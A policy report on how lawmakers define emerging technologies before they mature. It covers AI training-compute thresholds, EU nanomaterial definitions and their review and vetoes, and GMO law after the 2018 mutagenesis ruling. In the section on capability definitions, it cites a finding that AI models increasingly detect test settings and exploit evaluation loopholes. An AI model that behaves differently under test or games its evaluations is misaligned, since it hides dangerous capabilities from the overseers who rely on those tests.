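# Legal definitions of advanced AI written before the systems exist, and what earlier technologies show about them

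## What a legal definition does and why lawmakers write one early

A legal definition is the passage in a statute or regulation that sets out what a term covers in that law. When a legislature regulates a technology still in development, it has to write the definition before most of the things the definition will cover exist. Legislators and agencies have done this for nanomaterials, genetically modified organisms, powerful computers, new drugs and laboratory-made human embryos. In the 2020s they began doing it for the most capable AI models.

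A legal definition determines what a law covers, and it is separate from the duties the law imposes. If a town requires people to keep their dogs on a leash, the leash rule is the duty, and the town's definition of "dog" determines whether the owner of a wolf hybrid has to obey it. The council could rewrite either part without changing the other. A company must meet all of a law's duties if its product falls inside the definition and none of them if it falls just outside, however dangerous the product is.

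*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) distinguishes the clause that sets a regulation's scope ("this regulation applies to AI") from the clause that defines the term ("AI means..."). It argues that lawmakers should use a word in the scope clause only if they can define it well.

### Four kinds of definition

A threshold definition depends on a measured number. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, cites the US Department of Energy's 2010 definition of a "small electric motor" as one with an output between 0.25 and 3 horsepower. Anyone with the right instrument gets the same answer about whether a motor meets the definition, and a manufacturer knows the answer before building the motor.

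A functional definition classifies a thing by what it does or can do. A school that bans "anything that can record sound" has written one. The ban covers tape recorders, phones and any recording device that comes out next year, so functional wording tends to still apply as technology changes. Its weakness is that somebody has to find out what the thing can do.

A process-based definition classifies a thing by how it was made. "Organic" is an example. Two apples may be indistinguishable, and only the farmer's methods determine which one may be labeled organic. If growers invent a method that the drafters didn't foresee, its status depends on how the definition happens to be worded.

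A list definition names the covered or exempt items one by one. The US Environmental Protection Agency keeps an inventory of chemical substances that companies make or have made in the country, and any substance missing from the inventory is legally "new". This definition covers substances that nobody has invented yet, whereas a list of dangerous chemicals would leave out every new one until an official added it. Many statutes combine two or more of these kinds of definition.

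### Proxies and the two ways of getting it wrong

Suppose a legislature wants to regulate portable battery packs that are prone to catching fire. Testing a pack for this risk destroys it, so the drafters base the definition on stored energy in watt-hours, which anyone can read off the label. Stored energy is a proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for the one the lawmakers are worried about. Suppose also that ten packs are on sale and four of them are hazardous.

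| Pack | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watt-hours | 20 | 35 | 50 | 65 | 80 | 95 | 110 | 130 | 160 | 200 |
| Hazardous | no | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

With a threshold of 100 watt-hours or more, the law covers G, H, I and J. G and I are harmless, so their makers pay to comply with no benefit to safety. The definition is over-inclusive to that extent, because it covers things outside the law's purpose. It also misses C and F, which are hazardous, and a definition that misses things within the law's purpose is under-inclusive.

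| Threshold | Packs covered | Wrongly caught | Wrongly missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 watt-hours | 8 | 4 (D, E, G, I) | 0 |
| 100 watt-hours | 4 | 2 (G, I) | 2 (C, F) |
| 150 watt-hours | 2 | 1 (I) | 3 (C, F, H) |

The errors add up to four each time. A few other thresholds do slightly better (95 watt-hours gives three errors), but none gets below three, because packs that hold more energy are not always more dangerous. The threshold does determine who bears the mistakes, so choosing one is a policy decision, not a technical finding. A legislature that minds fires more than paperwork will choose 50, and one with a struggling battery industry may prefer 150.

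Then a manufacturer releases an eleventh battery pack, small and light, with a new chemistry that makes it a fire hazard at 30 watt-hours. None of the three thresholds covers it, so the definition has become worse even though the law hasn't changed.

### Naming the risk instead of the technology

Schuett collects six requirements for a legal definition. It should be neither over-inclusive nor under-inclusive. It should be precise enough that people can clearly tell whether a case falls under it, and understandable, at least in principle, to people without expert knowledge. It should be practicable, meaning that people can apply it with little effort using information they typically have. It should also be flexible enough to accommodate technical progress.

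These requirements differ in legal force. The ban on over-inclusion comes from proportionality, a principle in the EU treaties that limits Union action to what its objectives require. Precision and understandability rest on the EU principle of legal certainty and on the American vagueness doctrine, under which courts can strike down a statute whose meaning people have to guess. Practicability and flexibility are only good drafting practice. The requirements also conflict with each other. The battery threshold is about as precise and practicable as a rule can be, but it still misclassifies at least three in ten cases.

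Schuett argues that "AI" fails the most important of these tests. Definitions based on achieving goals in the world cover game-playing programs that don't need regulating. Some of them also exclude a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because it does not achieve its goals, even though this is the kind of car regulators should worry about. Definitions that compare machines with human intelligence are vague because "intelligence" is vague. One objection is that courts handle imprecise words all the time. Schuett answers that some words are vaguer than others, that "AI" is among the vaguest, and that leaving the matter to judges only passes the problem to them.

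Schuett proposes instead that lawmakers begin with the specific risk they want to reduce and define what causes it. That cause might be a technical approach (how developers make the system), an application (what people use it for) or a capability (what it can do). Schuett's examples are reinforcement learning, facial recognition and the ability to manipulate physical objects. By Schuett's own scoring, each of the three has flaws as a definition. Reinforcement learning is also used in harmless game-playing systems, and a vending machine can move physical objects just as an industrial robot can. So the paper recommends combining elements, as in a rule for "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning". *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a 2026 review essay on the work of the AI governance scholar Matthijs Maas, describes a similar view. It says Maas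 prefers to focus on capabilities and is sceptical of bans on techniques, which either have both civilian and military uses or do not map neatly onto identifiable harms.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* acknowledges that the amount of computation used to train a model is only a proxy for its capabilities, which are themselves a proxy for risk, and that a proxy for a proxy can easily stop serving its original purpose. One cause is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. But capabilities are much harder to measure than computation, and risk is harder still. Developers can also estimate computation before training starts, whereas generally no one can measure capabilities until training is over, which is too late for a rule about how to conduct the training.

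Schuett rates capability definitions as precise because many capabilities are binary, such as whether a system can manipulate its physical environment. That is fair for a robot arm, but much less convincing for a capability such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, where the answer depends on the novice, the tester and how hard the tester tries. Testing has also become less reliable since Schuett wrote. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Schuett seems right about what a definition should aim at, but a drafter still needs something to measure, and a crude proxy can be the better choice even when everyone agrees that it measures the wrong thing.

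### Collingridge's dilemma and the case for waiting

The standard reason for writing a definition early, when little is known, comes from David Collingridge's book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can still control it, but nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

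Controlling a technology late is difficult largely for political reasons. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, explains the argument that groups with an interest in keeping the technology form around it and obstruct control. Definitions face the same problem. One written before an industry exists has few identifiable losers, but ten years later every proposal to change which products it covers has many. Scholars often pair the dilemma with the pacing problem, which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. An early definition can also help supply the missing knowledge if the first duties attached to it are light, such as notifying a regulator.

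There is, however, a serious case for waiting. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for AI, in which acting too early can entrench ineffective measures and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. A definition based on the wrong feature can entrench a mistake because firms build their compliance around it. Existing law may also cover more than supporters of new law assume. *Architecture Without an Architect?* argues that AI mostly accelerates and transforms activities that already fall within traditional jurisdictions, and cites early rules for cyberspace as examples of over-extension.

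Some historical evidence also supports waiting. *Social Control of Technological Risks* rejects the dilemma in its strongest form. Industrial countries put millions of polluting cars on the road before controlling their emissions, and the late controls largely worked because the mechanism of harm was familiar. Even a new engine emits pollutants whose behaviour chemists understand. Civil aviation and nuclear power lacked that advantage, but engineers could build several layers of protection into a fairly small number of sites run by competent operators.

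This may not offer much comfort about AI. The same article lists "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hardest risks to manage, which fairly describes software that performs thousands of different tasks. Waiting for harm before imposing controls is also tolerable only where the damage is neither sudden nor irreversible. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), on British policy, acknowledges a strong temptation to delay until the technology's path is clearer, but warns that waiting too long could let significant harms emerge before protections are in place.

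Collingridge's remedy was to make decisions that people can correct and to keep other options open. Two legal devices serve this purpose. A review clause requires somebody to re-examine a definition by a set date or at intervals, and a delegated power lets an agency, or in the EU the European Commission, change part of a law without a new act of the legislature. Genus and Stirling highlight Collingridge's often overlooked point that when people lack knowledge of a new technology, what they know about similar decisions may still keep them from big mistakes. This is why this report studies how earlier definitions fared.

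### Statutory and regulatory definitions

A legal definition can appear in a statute, which a legislature passes, or in a regulation, which an agency writes, normally under authority from a statute. Agencies can bring in more specialist knowledge and can revise their rules more easily than legislatures can revise statutes, although in the United States the usual process of publishing a proposal and answering public comments takes from several months to several years. Statutory definitions have more democratic legitimacy and are harder to overturn in court. Many laws use both, with a general definition in the statute and a detailed one in the agency's rule.

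This arrangement can be challenged in court, as happened with the small electric motor. Congress had defined the term in an energy statute, but too loosely to settle every case, and the Department of Energy filled the gap with its range of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were too powerful to be "small". The department won in 2011 because the court found the statute ambiguous and applied *Chevron* deference, a doctrine that required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute.

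The Supreme Court abolished that doctrine in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. A court hearing the motor case today could decide for itself which reading of the statute was better. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* concludes that Congress can still let an agency define a term, provided it does so explicitly. Drafters who expect a number to go out of date therefore have to grant the power to change it at the outset. They also have to guess which parts of the definition will need changing, because a power to raise or lower a threshold may not include a power to change what is measured.

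### Training compute, the proxy most AI laws use

When lawmakers define AI models by a number, they have mostly chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Models tend to become more capable as developers use more compute to train them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, adds that developers can estimate the figure in advance, that outsiders can check it, and that it tracks cost, which directs regulation towards the companies with the most resources.

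For a standard language model the estimate needs two quantities. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text, often parts of words, on which the developer trains it. The approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. Computing a prediction takes about two, and working backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four.

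Llama 3-70B, a model from Meta, has about 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. Jacob Austin and colleagues do the sum in *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs* (2025), a chapter of their online textbook *How to Scale Your Model*:

- 6 × 70 billion = 4.2 × 10^11 operations per token
- 4.2 × 10^11 × 15 trillion tokens = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That total is a little under two-thirds of the EU AI Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold and about one-sixteenth of the 10^26 figure common in American statutes and bills.

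A second method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the share of peak speed they actually achieve. Austin and colleagues estimate that the same training run would take about 44 days on 8,960 Google chips, each capable of 4.59 × 10^14 operations a second and running at 40% of that peak.

The shortcut is fairly accurate for models of this type. For Llama 3.1 405B, a larger Meta model, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with the shortcut and 4.06 × 10^25 with a detailed count, a difference of about 6%. The formula needs adjusting for "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, so it should count only those active parameters. It also needs adjusting for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from their scores. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) still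 uses the factor of six for the learning step, but adds the compute used to generate the answers and to run a reference model over them.

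## The European Union's size limit for nanomaterials

A nanometre (nm) is a billionth of a metre, and a human hair is roughly 80,000 nm thick. A substance can behave differently when its particles are smaller than about 100 nm. Titanium dioxide, the white pigment in most paint, becomes nearly transparent at that scale, which makes it useful in sunscreen. Particles this small can also cross barriers in the body that stop larger ones. A 2008 European Commission review found that existing EU law covered the risks in principle but did not mention nanomaterials by name. In 2009 the European Parliament asked for a science-based definition in EU legislation. The Commission responded with its *Commission Recommendation of 18 October 2011 on the definition of nanomaterial* (2011).

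### What the 2011 definition covered

Under the Recommendation, a material is a nanomaterial if at least 50% of its particles, counted by number, measure between 1 and 100 nm in one or more external dimensions. A fibre 20 nm wide and a millimetre long therefore qualifies. The particles can be loose or clumped together. In a clump, the size of the individual particles counts, because clumped particles may behave like loose ones and may later separate. The definition covers natural and accidental particles as well as manufactured ones, so soot can qualify. The Commission also added three forms of carbon by name (fullerenes, graphene flakes and single-wall carbon nanotubes), because they can measure less than 1 nm in some direction.

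The Commission wanted size to be the only test, "without regard to hazard or risk". This is nearly the opposite of Schuett's advice that lawmakers should begin with the risk they want to reduce. But the Commission meant the definition for use in many laws, each with its own requirements for nanomaterials. A harmless powder could be a nanomaterial without being subject to any requirements. Lawmakers could also exempt some nanomaterials from a particular law, or extend that law to particles larger than 100 nm.

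The Commission's recommendation was not legally binding. The Commission "invited" governments, EU agencies and companies to use its wording, which gained legal force only where a binding law adopted it. REACH, the EU's main chemicals regulation, did so. Since 1 January 2020, companies that make or import at least a tonne a year of a substance in nano form have had to meet specific registration requirements, according to *Nanomaterials*, a guide to EU law from the Swiss Federal Office of Public Health.

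### Where 100 nm and 50% came from

The European Commission openly acknowledged that its numbers had little scientific basis. Its scientific committee had reported that people commonly used 100 nm as the upper limit "by general consensus", but that no scientific evidence showed it to be the right value. The committee thought a single upper limit might be too crude. The properties of particles do not change abruptly at 100 nm.

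The percentage had an even weaker basis. The Commission wrote that there was "no unequivocal scientific basis" for saying that materials with less than a particular share of nanoscale particles would not show nano-specific properties. Its advisers had suggested 0.15%, a figure that came from statistics rather than toxicology. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 99.7% of values lie within three standard deviations of the average, which leaves about 0.15% in each tail.

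The Commission chose 50%, more than 300 times as much. It said that a great many materials would meet the lower figure and that a definition for regulators needed a narrower scope. It accepted that a material with even a small number of nanoparticles might sometimes justify a safety assessment, but thought it misleading to call that material a nanomaterial. It still allowed lawmakers to replace 50% with a figure between 1% and 50% in specific cases where concerns about the environment, health, safety or competitiveness warranted it.

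The 50% threshold was a policy choice about how many materials regulators could reasonably handle, and the Commission more or less said so. The choice was reasonable, but the number was hard to defend later because anyone who preferred 10% could point out that the Commission had no evidence for 50%.

### Counting particles and weighing them

The percentage of a powder that counts as nano depends on whether it is measured by number of particles or by mass. Suppose a powder contains equal numbers of 50 nm and 500 nm spheres of the same material. By number, it is exactly 50% nano, so it meets the definition. But mass rises with the cube of the diameter, so each large sphere weighs 1,000 times as much as each small one, and the small spheres make up only about 0.1% of the mass.

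The same two sizes in other proportions give these figures:

| Share of 50 nm spheres by number | Share by mass |
|---|---|
| 0.15% | 0.00015% |
| 10% | 0.011% |
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 99.9% | 50% |

A rule requiring 50% by mass would not cover this powder until 999 of every 1,000 particles were nano-sized. The scientific committee recommended counting particles because a small fraction of the mass may contain most of them.

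Counting particles is also harder than weighing them. The Commission acknowledged that measuring particle sizes was often difficult, that different methods might not give comparable results, and that harmonised methods did not yet exist. The advisers' figure of 0.15% would have been even harder to apply, because if a laboratory measures 500 particles under a microscope, 0.15% of them is less than one particle. Laboratories could apply the definition consistently only where they shared a method of measurement.

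### The surface-area shortcut

The Commission offered an easier test for dry powders. Laboratories can find a powder's total surface area by measuring how much nitrogen gas sticks to it. Small particles have more surface for their volume than large ones, so surface area can serve as a proxy for size.

The Commission set the line at 60 square metres of surface per cubic centimetre of material, which follows from the geometry of a sphere 100 nm across. A sphere of diameter *d* has a surface of π*d*² and a volume of π*d*³/6, so

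surface ÷ volume = 6 ÷ *d*.

Since 100 nm is 0.00001 cm, the ratio is 6 ÷ 0.00001 = 600,000 square centimetres per cubic centimetre. A square metre is 10,000 square centimetres, so the ratio equals 60 m²/cm³.

If every particle is a solid sphere of the same size, a reading above 60 m²/cm³ means that the particles are smaller than 100 nm. Real powders are less uniform. The mixture of 50 nm and 500 nm spheres gives only about 12 m²/cm³, even though half its particles are nano-sized, because the large spheres contribute nearly all the volume. The ratio also depends on shape. It is about 4 divided by the diameter for a long fibre and about 2 divided by the thickness for a thin plate, so fibres and plates of exactly 100 nm give about 40 and 20 m²/cm³.

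The Commission therefore allowed a reading above 60 to show that a material was a nanomaterial, but did not allow a company to use a low reading to show that its material wasn't one. If the particle count and the surface area gave conflicting results, the count was to prevail. This is a sensible way to use an inexpensive proxy, though it helps regulators more than it helps a company trying to prove that it falls outside the definition.

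### A review seven and a half years late

The Recommendation's review clause called for the Commission to re-examine the definition by December 2014, and in particular to consider whether to raise or lower the 50% threshold. The review ran from 2013 to 2021 and led to the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 10 June 2022 on the definition of nanomaterial* (2022), seven and a half years after the deadline. The old wording stayed in use in the meantime.

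The Commission kept the range of 1 to 100 nm, the count by number and the 50%. It told readers, in a statement that CosmeticOBS's *The European Commission publishes its new recommendation on the definition of nanomaterials* (2022) quotes, that the revision would not significantly alter decisions already made about particular materials. Most of the changes were at the edges:

- A nanomaterial now had to "consist of" solid particles, where the old text had said "contain". This removed liquid droplets and micelles (tiny clusters of soap-like molecules), whose size keeps changing.
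- Large solid objects with a nano-sized internal or surface structure, such as coatings and some ceramics, fell outside.
- Lawmakers lost the option of using a threshold between 1% and 50% in special cases.
- A general rule for very thin rods and plates replaced the three named forms of carbon.
- The 60 m²/cm³ test disappeared, and a new rule excluded any material below 6 m²/cm³.

Lists often omit things similar to those they name, and the 2022 rule for rods and plates fixed one such omission. The 2011 definition had a lower limit of 1 nm, with exceptions for listed materials such as graphene. A single layer of molybdenum disulphide, which electronics researchers study alongside graphene, is about 0.65 nm thick. It was not on the list, so the 2011 definition did not cover a wide flake of it. The 2022 wording covers any plate thinner than 1 nm and wider than 100 nm, whatever its chemistry.

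More oddly, the new surface-area rule excludes some materials that would pass the particle count. Its threshold of 6 m²/cm³ corresponds, by the same formula as before, to spheres 1,000 nm across. Suppose a powder contains equal numbers of 50 nm and 5,000 nm spheres. Half its particles are nano-sized, so it was a nanomaterial under the 2011 text. Its surface area is only about 1.2 m²/cm³, so it is not one under the 2022 text. The rule does, however, spare makers of coarse powders a difficult particle count.

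ANSES (2023), France's agency for food, environmental and occupational health, called the revised definition too restrictive and warned that it might reduce the protection of health and the environment. It objected that the definition no longer covered the tiny capsules of fat and similar molecules that companies are developing to carry substances in medicine, nutrition and agriculture. It also argued that terms such as "solid state" and "identifiable" had no agreed meaning and would cause new disputes. ANSES wanted the broadest possible definition, based on size alone, with each sector's law then deciding which nanomaterials needed labels or safety checks. The Commission had taken the same position on that last point in 2011.

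### Parliament's two vetoes on food

The 50% threshold caused the most trouble in food law. Since December 2014, food companies have had to write "[nano]" after any ingredient in the form of an engineered nanomaterial. According to the Swiss Federal Office of Public Health, the legal definition covers intentionally produced material with dimensions "of the order of 100 nm or less" and larger structures that keep properties characteristic of the nanoscale. The definition gives no percentage, so a company whose ingredient contains 20% nanoparticles cannot tell from the text whether it needs the label.

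The legislature gave the Commission a delegated power to adapt this definition to scientific progress or to internationally agreed definitions. The Commission has twice tried to use this power to introduce the 50% rule, and Parliament has blocked it both times.

Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's procedures, records the first veto, in March 2014, as 402 votes to 258 with 14 abstentions. The draft included the 50% figure, but the objections Parltrack summarises concern the Commission's exemption for every food additive already on the EU's approved lists. The Commission argued that "nano" on a label would make consumers think an additive was new when manufacturers had used it in that form for decades. Members replied that the labelling law did not distinguish between old and new nanomaterials, and that additives were precisely the ingredients likely to contain them. EU Reporter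 gave the same reason for the vote and added that the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) recommended a 10% threshold.

By the second attempt, the percentage had become a main objection. In the European Parliament's *Motion for a resolution on the Commission delegated regulation* (2024), members called 50% "arbitrary" and less protective than the way France and some other countries already interpreted the existing law. They also argued that the Commission had exceeded its delegated power. That argument had some merit, because the Commission was entitled to adapt the definition to scientific progress but had written in 2011 that science did not support any particular percentage.

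The motion passed on 24 April 2024 by 388 votes to 188, with 47 abstentions, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Objection pursuant to Rule 111(3)*. The European Parliament's minutes, *Objection pursuant to Rule 111(3)* (2024), record that a veto needed a majority of all members, or 353 of 705. The Greens voted for it unanimously and the Socialists almost unanimously, while 129 of the 158 members of the centre-right European People's Party who took part voted against. French members backed the veto by 62 to 3, and Dutch members split 13 to 13.

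Parliament can accept or reject a delegated act but cannot amend it, so members who wanted a 10% threshold could not add it. They vetoed the proposed threshold because they considered it too high, which left the definition without one. French inspectors use 10% as their cut-off, but the EU text does not require inspectors elsewhere to do the same. The same EU regulation may therefore require a "[nano]" label on an ingredient with 30% nanoparticles in France but not in another member state.

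### Ten per cent or fifty

As a precaution, EFSA recommended considering a lower threshold for food, such as 10%, because of uncertainty about safety. The European Parliament quotes ANSES as saying that the 50% threshold "is not based on sound scientific arguments". Members also cited the French inspections as proof that a 10% rule was workable. A lower threshold would affect some common additives. Iron oxide, used to colour dairy products, baked goods and some breakfast cereals, may contain a significant share of nanoparticles, though less than half.

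The Commission wanted objective criteria that would settle disputes over interpretation, and it expected its draft to affect very few materials. The Dutch National Institute for Public Health and the Environment (RIVM, 2024) gives the fullest defence of this approach. It points out that 50% corresponds to the median particle, the one in the middle when all the particles are ordered by size. The median is a standard result of some measuring techniques. The draft would also have explained which particles to count in a clump. With both rules, a food company and an inspector could have reached the same answer fairly easily.

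RIVM also doubts that a 10% threshold would protect consumers any better. EFSA already looks for nano-specific risks in ingredients with fewer than 50% nanoparticles, and did so for the food colouring E 171 (titanium dioxide). The EU banned E 171 from food in 2022, although it did not meet the 50% threshold.

RIVM seems right about safety, but the "[nano]" label exists to inform people. Parliament had complained in 2014 that the Commission was confusing those two purposes. In RIVM's example, an ingredient with 49% nanoparticles needs no label, which gives little help to a shopper who wants to avoid them. On the other hand, a 10% rule would require "[nano]" on the mixture in the table above when nanoparticles made up about 0.01% of its weight. Which figure is better depends on what people take the word to mean, which more toxicology can't determine.

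The dispute over the number may also have distracted from weak enforcement, which a new definition would not have fixed. The European Parliament attributed the shortage of labels mainly to weak enforcement and much less to unclear wording. It noted that ANSES had listed 37 nano-substances in more than 900 food products, and that consumer groups in several countries kept finding nanoparticles in additives.

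### The cosmetics definition, before and after the 2026 reform

The legislature wrote a separate definition for cosmetics in 2009. It covers an "insoluble or biopersistent and intentionally manufactured material" with external dimensions or an internal structure between 1 and 100 nm. "Biopersistent" means that the body does not readily break the material down. Limiting the definition to insoluble or biopersistent materials makes sense for products that people put on their skin, because a particle that dissolves no longer exists as a particle. It also adds an element of risk, which the Commission left out of the general definition in its first Recommendation two years later.

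The extra conditions are also uncertain. The definition gives no figure for how slowly a material must dissolve or what share of its particles must be nano-sized. The term "intentionally manufactured" has also caused disagreement. *Nanomaterials in cosmetics*, an article from the law firm Simmons & Simmons, reports that in July 2021 the Commission took the view that nanoparticles arising naturally or incidentally fell outside the definition, while two French authorities published a different position the same month.

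The Commission expected to replace this wording. The National Law Review reported that when the Commission consulted the public on cosmetics law, it listed inconsistent definitions of nanomaterials among the shortcomings to fix. After publishing the 2022 Recommendation, the Commission said it expected each sector to adopt the new definition. Cosmetics law had apparently not done so by October 2025, when the Nanotechnology Industries Association (2025), a trade body, described what would happen if it did.

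The EU then approved a reform of the cosmetics regulation in late 2026, as part of a chemicals package known as Omnibus VI. Parliament approved it on 22 October by 477 votes to 59, with 41 abstentions, according to Premium Beauty News' *EU* (2026). EU governments approved it in November, and The Brussels Times' *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (2026) reported that publication in the EU's Official Journal was due before the end of the year.

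The reform left the definition of nanomaterial in Article 2 of the cosmetics regulation unchanged, even though lawmakers had a newer definition available and an official finding that the old one was inconsistent with other laws. The agreed text, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), amends other articles and the annexes. The reform did change a duty attached to the definition. Companies previously had to notify the Commission six months before selling a cosmetic that contained nanomaterials. The Commission had proposed to drop this separate notification, but negotiators restored it without the six-month wait, according to *Chemicals*, the European Parliament's press release on the deal.

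### The American alternative

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), by contrast, declined to adopt a regulatory definition. In its June 2014 guidance, *Considering Whether an FDA-Regulated Product Involves the Application of Nanotechnology*, the agency instead told companies to ask two questions. The first is whether the material was engineered to have an external dimension, or an internal or surface structure, of approximately 1 to 100 nm. The second is whether it was engineered to show physical, chemical or biological properties that are due to its dimensions, even if those dimensions are as large as 1,000 nm. The guidance applies to the product if the answer to either question is yes.

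The question about properties is a functional test. It covers a 300 nm drug particle designed to dissolve faster because it is small, which the EU's general definition would exclude. The drawback is uncertainty, since somebody has to work out which properties come from size. That is manageable for a new medicine, because the manufacturer has to submit extensive data to the agency anyway. It would be much harder for an inspector checking whether the label on a packet of cake decorations is lawful.

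EU food law already has something similar in its reference to larger structures that keep nanoscale properties. The five texts compare as follows:

| Text | Size range | Share of particles | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 Recommendation | 1–100 nm | 50%, or 1–50% in special cases | Three forms of carbon included by name |
| 2022 Recommendation | 1–100 nm, plus thinner rods and plates | 50% | Solid particles; at least 6 m²/cm³ |
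| EU food law | "Of the order of 100 nm or less", or larger with nanoscale properties | No figure | Intentionally produced |
| EU cosmetics law | 1–100 nm | No figure | Intentionally manufactured; insoluble or biopersistent |
| FDA guidance | About 1–100 nm, or up to 1,000 nm with size-dependent properties | No figure | Engineered |

A deliberately made, insoluble powder with 30% of its particles under 100 nm is not a nanomaterial under either Recommendation. French inspectors would treat it as one in food, and whether it counts as one in a face cream is open to argument.

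### The titanium dioxide cases

Titanium dioxide was also the subject of a long court battle over its hazard classification, which is separate from the nanomaterial definition. A hazard classification is an official finding that a substance is dangerous in a particular way. In a regulation published in 2020, the Commission classified titanium dioxide as suspected of causing cancer when inhaled. The classification applied to powders containing 1% or more of particles with an aerodynamic diameter of 10 micrometres or less. Ten micrometres is 10,000 nm, or 100 times the upper limit for a nanomaterial, so the classification could cover powders with no nanoparticles.

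Manufacturers and users of the pigment sued, and the EU's General Court annulled the classification in November 2022, in Case T-279/20 and two joined cases. The Commission had relied on a scientific committee's opinion, which relied on a study of rats that developed lung tumours after breathing the dust. The study would be a poor guide to ordinary exposure if the rats had inhaled so much dust that their lungs could no longer clear it. The committee estimated how much space the dust took up from the density of single particles. But the particles form clumps with gaps in them, so the same weight of dust fills more of the lung. The court held that the committee had made a manifest error by not taking this into account. It also held that the law allowed a cancer classification only for a substance's intrinsic properties, whereas this danger came from particles building up in the lungs.

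France and the Commission appealed, and the Court of Justice dismissed their appeals on 1 August 2025. It agreed that the scientific committee had failed to take all relevant factors into account when it assessed the study. The Commission lost because the evidence for its claim about harm had a gap, not because of the 1 to 100 nm range or the 50% rule. Its definition of nanomaterial contains no claim about harm, so a challenger could not defeat it in the same way, even if its numbers were arbitrary.

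## Genetically modified organisms in European Union law

EU law treats plants differently depending on how breeders changed their genes. The main law, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001), defines a genetically modified organism (GMO) as an organism, other than a human being, whose genetic material has changed "in a way that does not occur naturally by mating and/or natural recombination". Recombination is the reshuffling of genes that happens when organisms reproduce. Anyone who wants to grow a GMO in the open or sell it must first assess its risks to health and the environment and get official consent. The product must carry a label, and its seller must monitor it for harmful effects afterwards.

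### Three lists of techniques

The word "naturally" is open to dispute because almost nothing in modern plant breeding happens without human help. The drafters therefore added lists of techniques in two annexes.

| List | Techniques | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Annex I A, part 1 | Inserting genetic material prepared outside the organism; fusing cells in ways that do not happen naturally | The result is a GMO |
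| Annex I A, part 2 | In vitro fertilisation; natural processes by which bacteria take up or exchange DNA; multiplying a plant's sets of chromosomes | The result is not a GMO |
| Annex I B | Mutagenesis; fusing cells of plants that can exchange genes through traditional breeding | The result is exempt from the Directive |

The techniques in the last two rows keep their status only if they do not involve recombinant nucleic acid molecules, which are genetic material joined together in a laboratory. The Directive does not define "mutagenesis". Its preamble adds only that the law should not apply to techniques that breeders and others have conventionally used for various purposes and that have "a long safety record". Inf'OGM, a French publication critical of GMOs, traces this idea back to a 1988 Commission proposal.

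The Directive allowed the Commission to adapt several annexes to technical progress, but not these two. So only a new law or a court could settle the status of a new breeding technique that fitted the lists badly.

### Random mutagenesis and gene editing

DNA is a long string made of four kinds of chemical "letters", and a mutation is a change in the string. Mutations happen constantly by accident. In random mutagenesis, breeders speed this up with radiation or chemicals. They treat a large batch of seeds, grow them and keep the few plants with a useful new trait. Those plants also carry many other mutations that the breeders did not choose and usually don't know about, although later crossing removes some of them.

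Gene editing changes DNA at a chosen place. In CRISPR-Cas9, the best-known method, a guide molecule that matches the target sequence leads a cutting enzyme to it. When the cell repairs the cut, it often loses or adds a few letters of DNA, which can switch a gene off. The enzyme sometimes cuts in the wrong place. The finished plant need not contain any foreign DNA, unlike a transgenic plant, which carries a gene from a species it could not breed with. In 2012, eleven years after the Directive, researchers first showed that CRISPR-Cas9 could be used for editing. On a literal reading, though, gene editing is a form of mutagenesis, which the Directive exempted.

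### The 2018 ruling

In March 2015 the Confédération paysanne, a French farmers' union, and eight associations went to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to make France end its exemption for mutagenesis and ban the herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape varieties made with it. They argued that newer kinds of mutagenesis could produce the same herbicide-tolerant crops as transgenesis, with the same risks, such as resistant weeds and heavier spraying. The French government replied that those risks came from how farmers grew the crops, and that targeted mutations resembled spontaneous ones. The Conseil d'État asked the EU's Court of Justice what the Directive meant.

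In Case C-528/16, *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2018), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that every plant made by mutagenesis is a GMO, including the old irradiated varieties, because radiation, chemicals and genetic engineering all alter genetic material in a way that does not occur naturally. The list of techniques that produce GMOs omits mutagenesis, but it is open-ended because it begins with "inter alia". Annex I B also calls mutagenesis a technique of "genetic modification".

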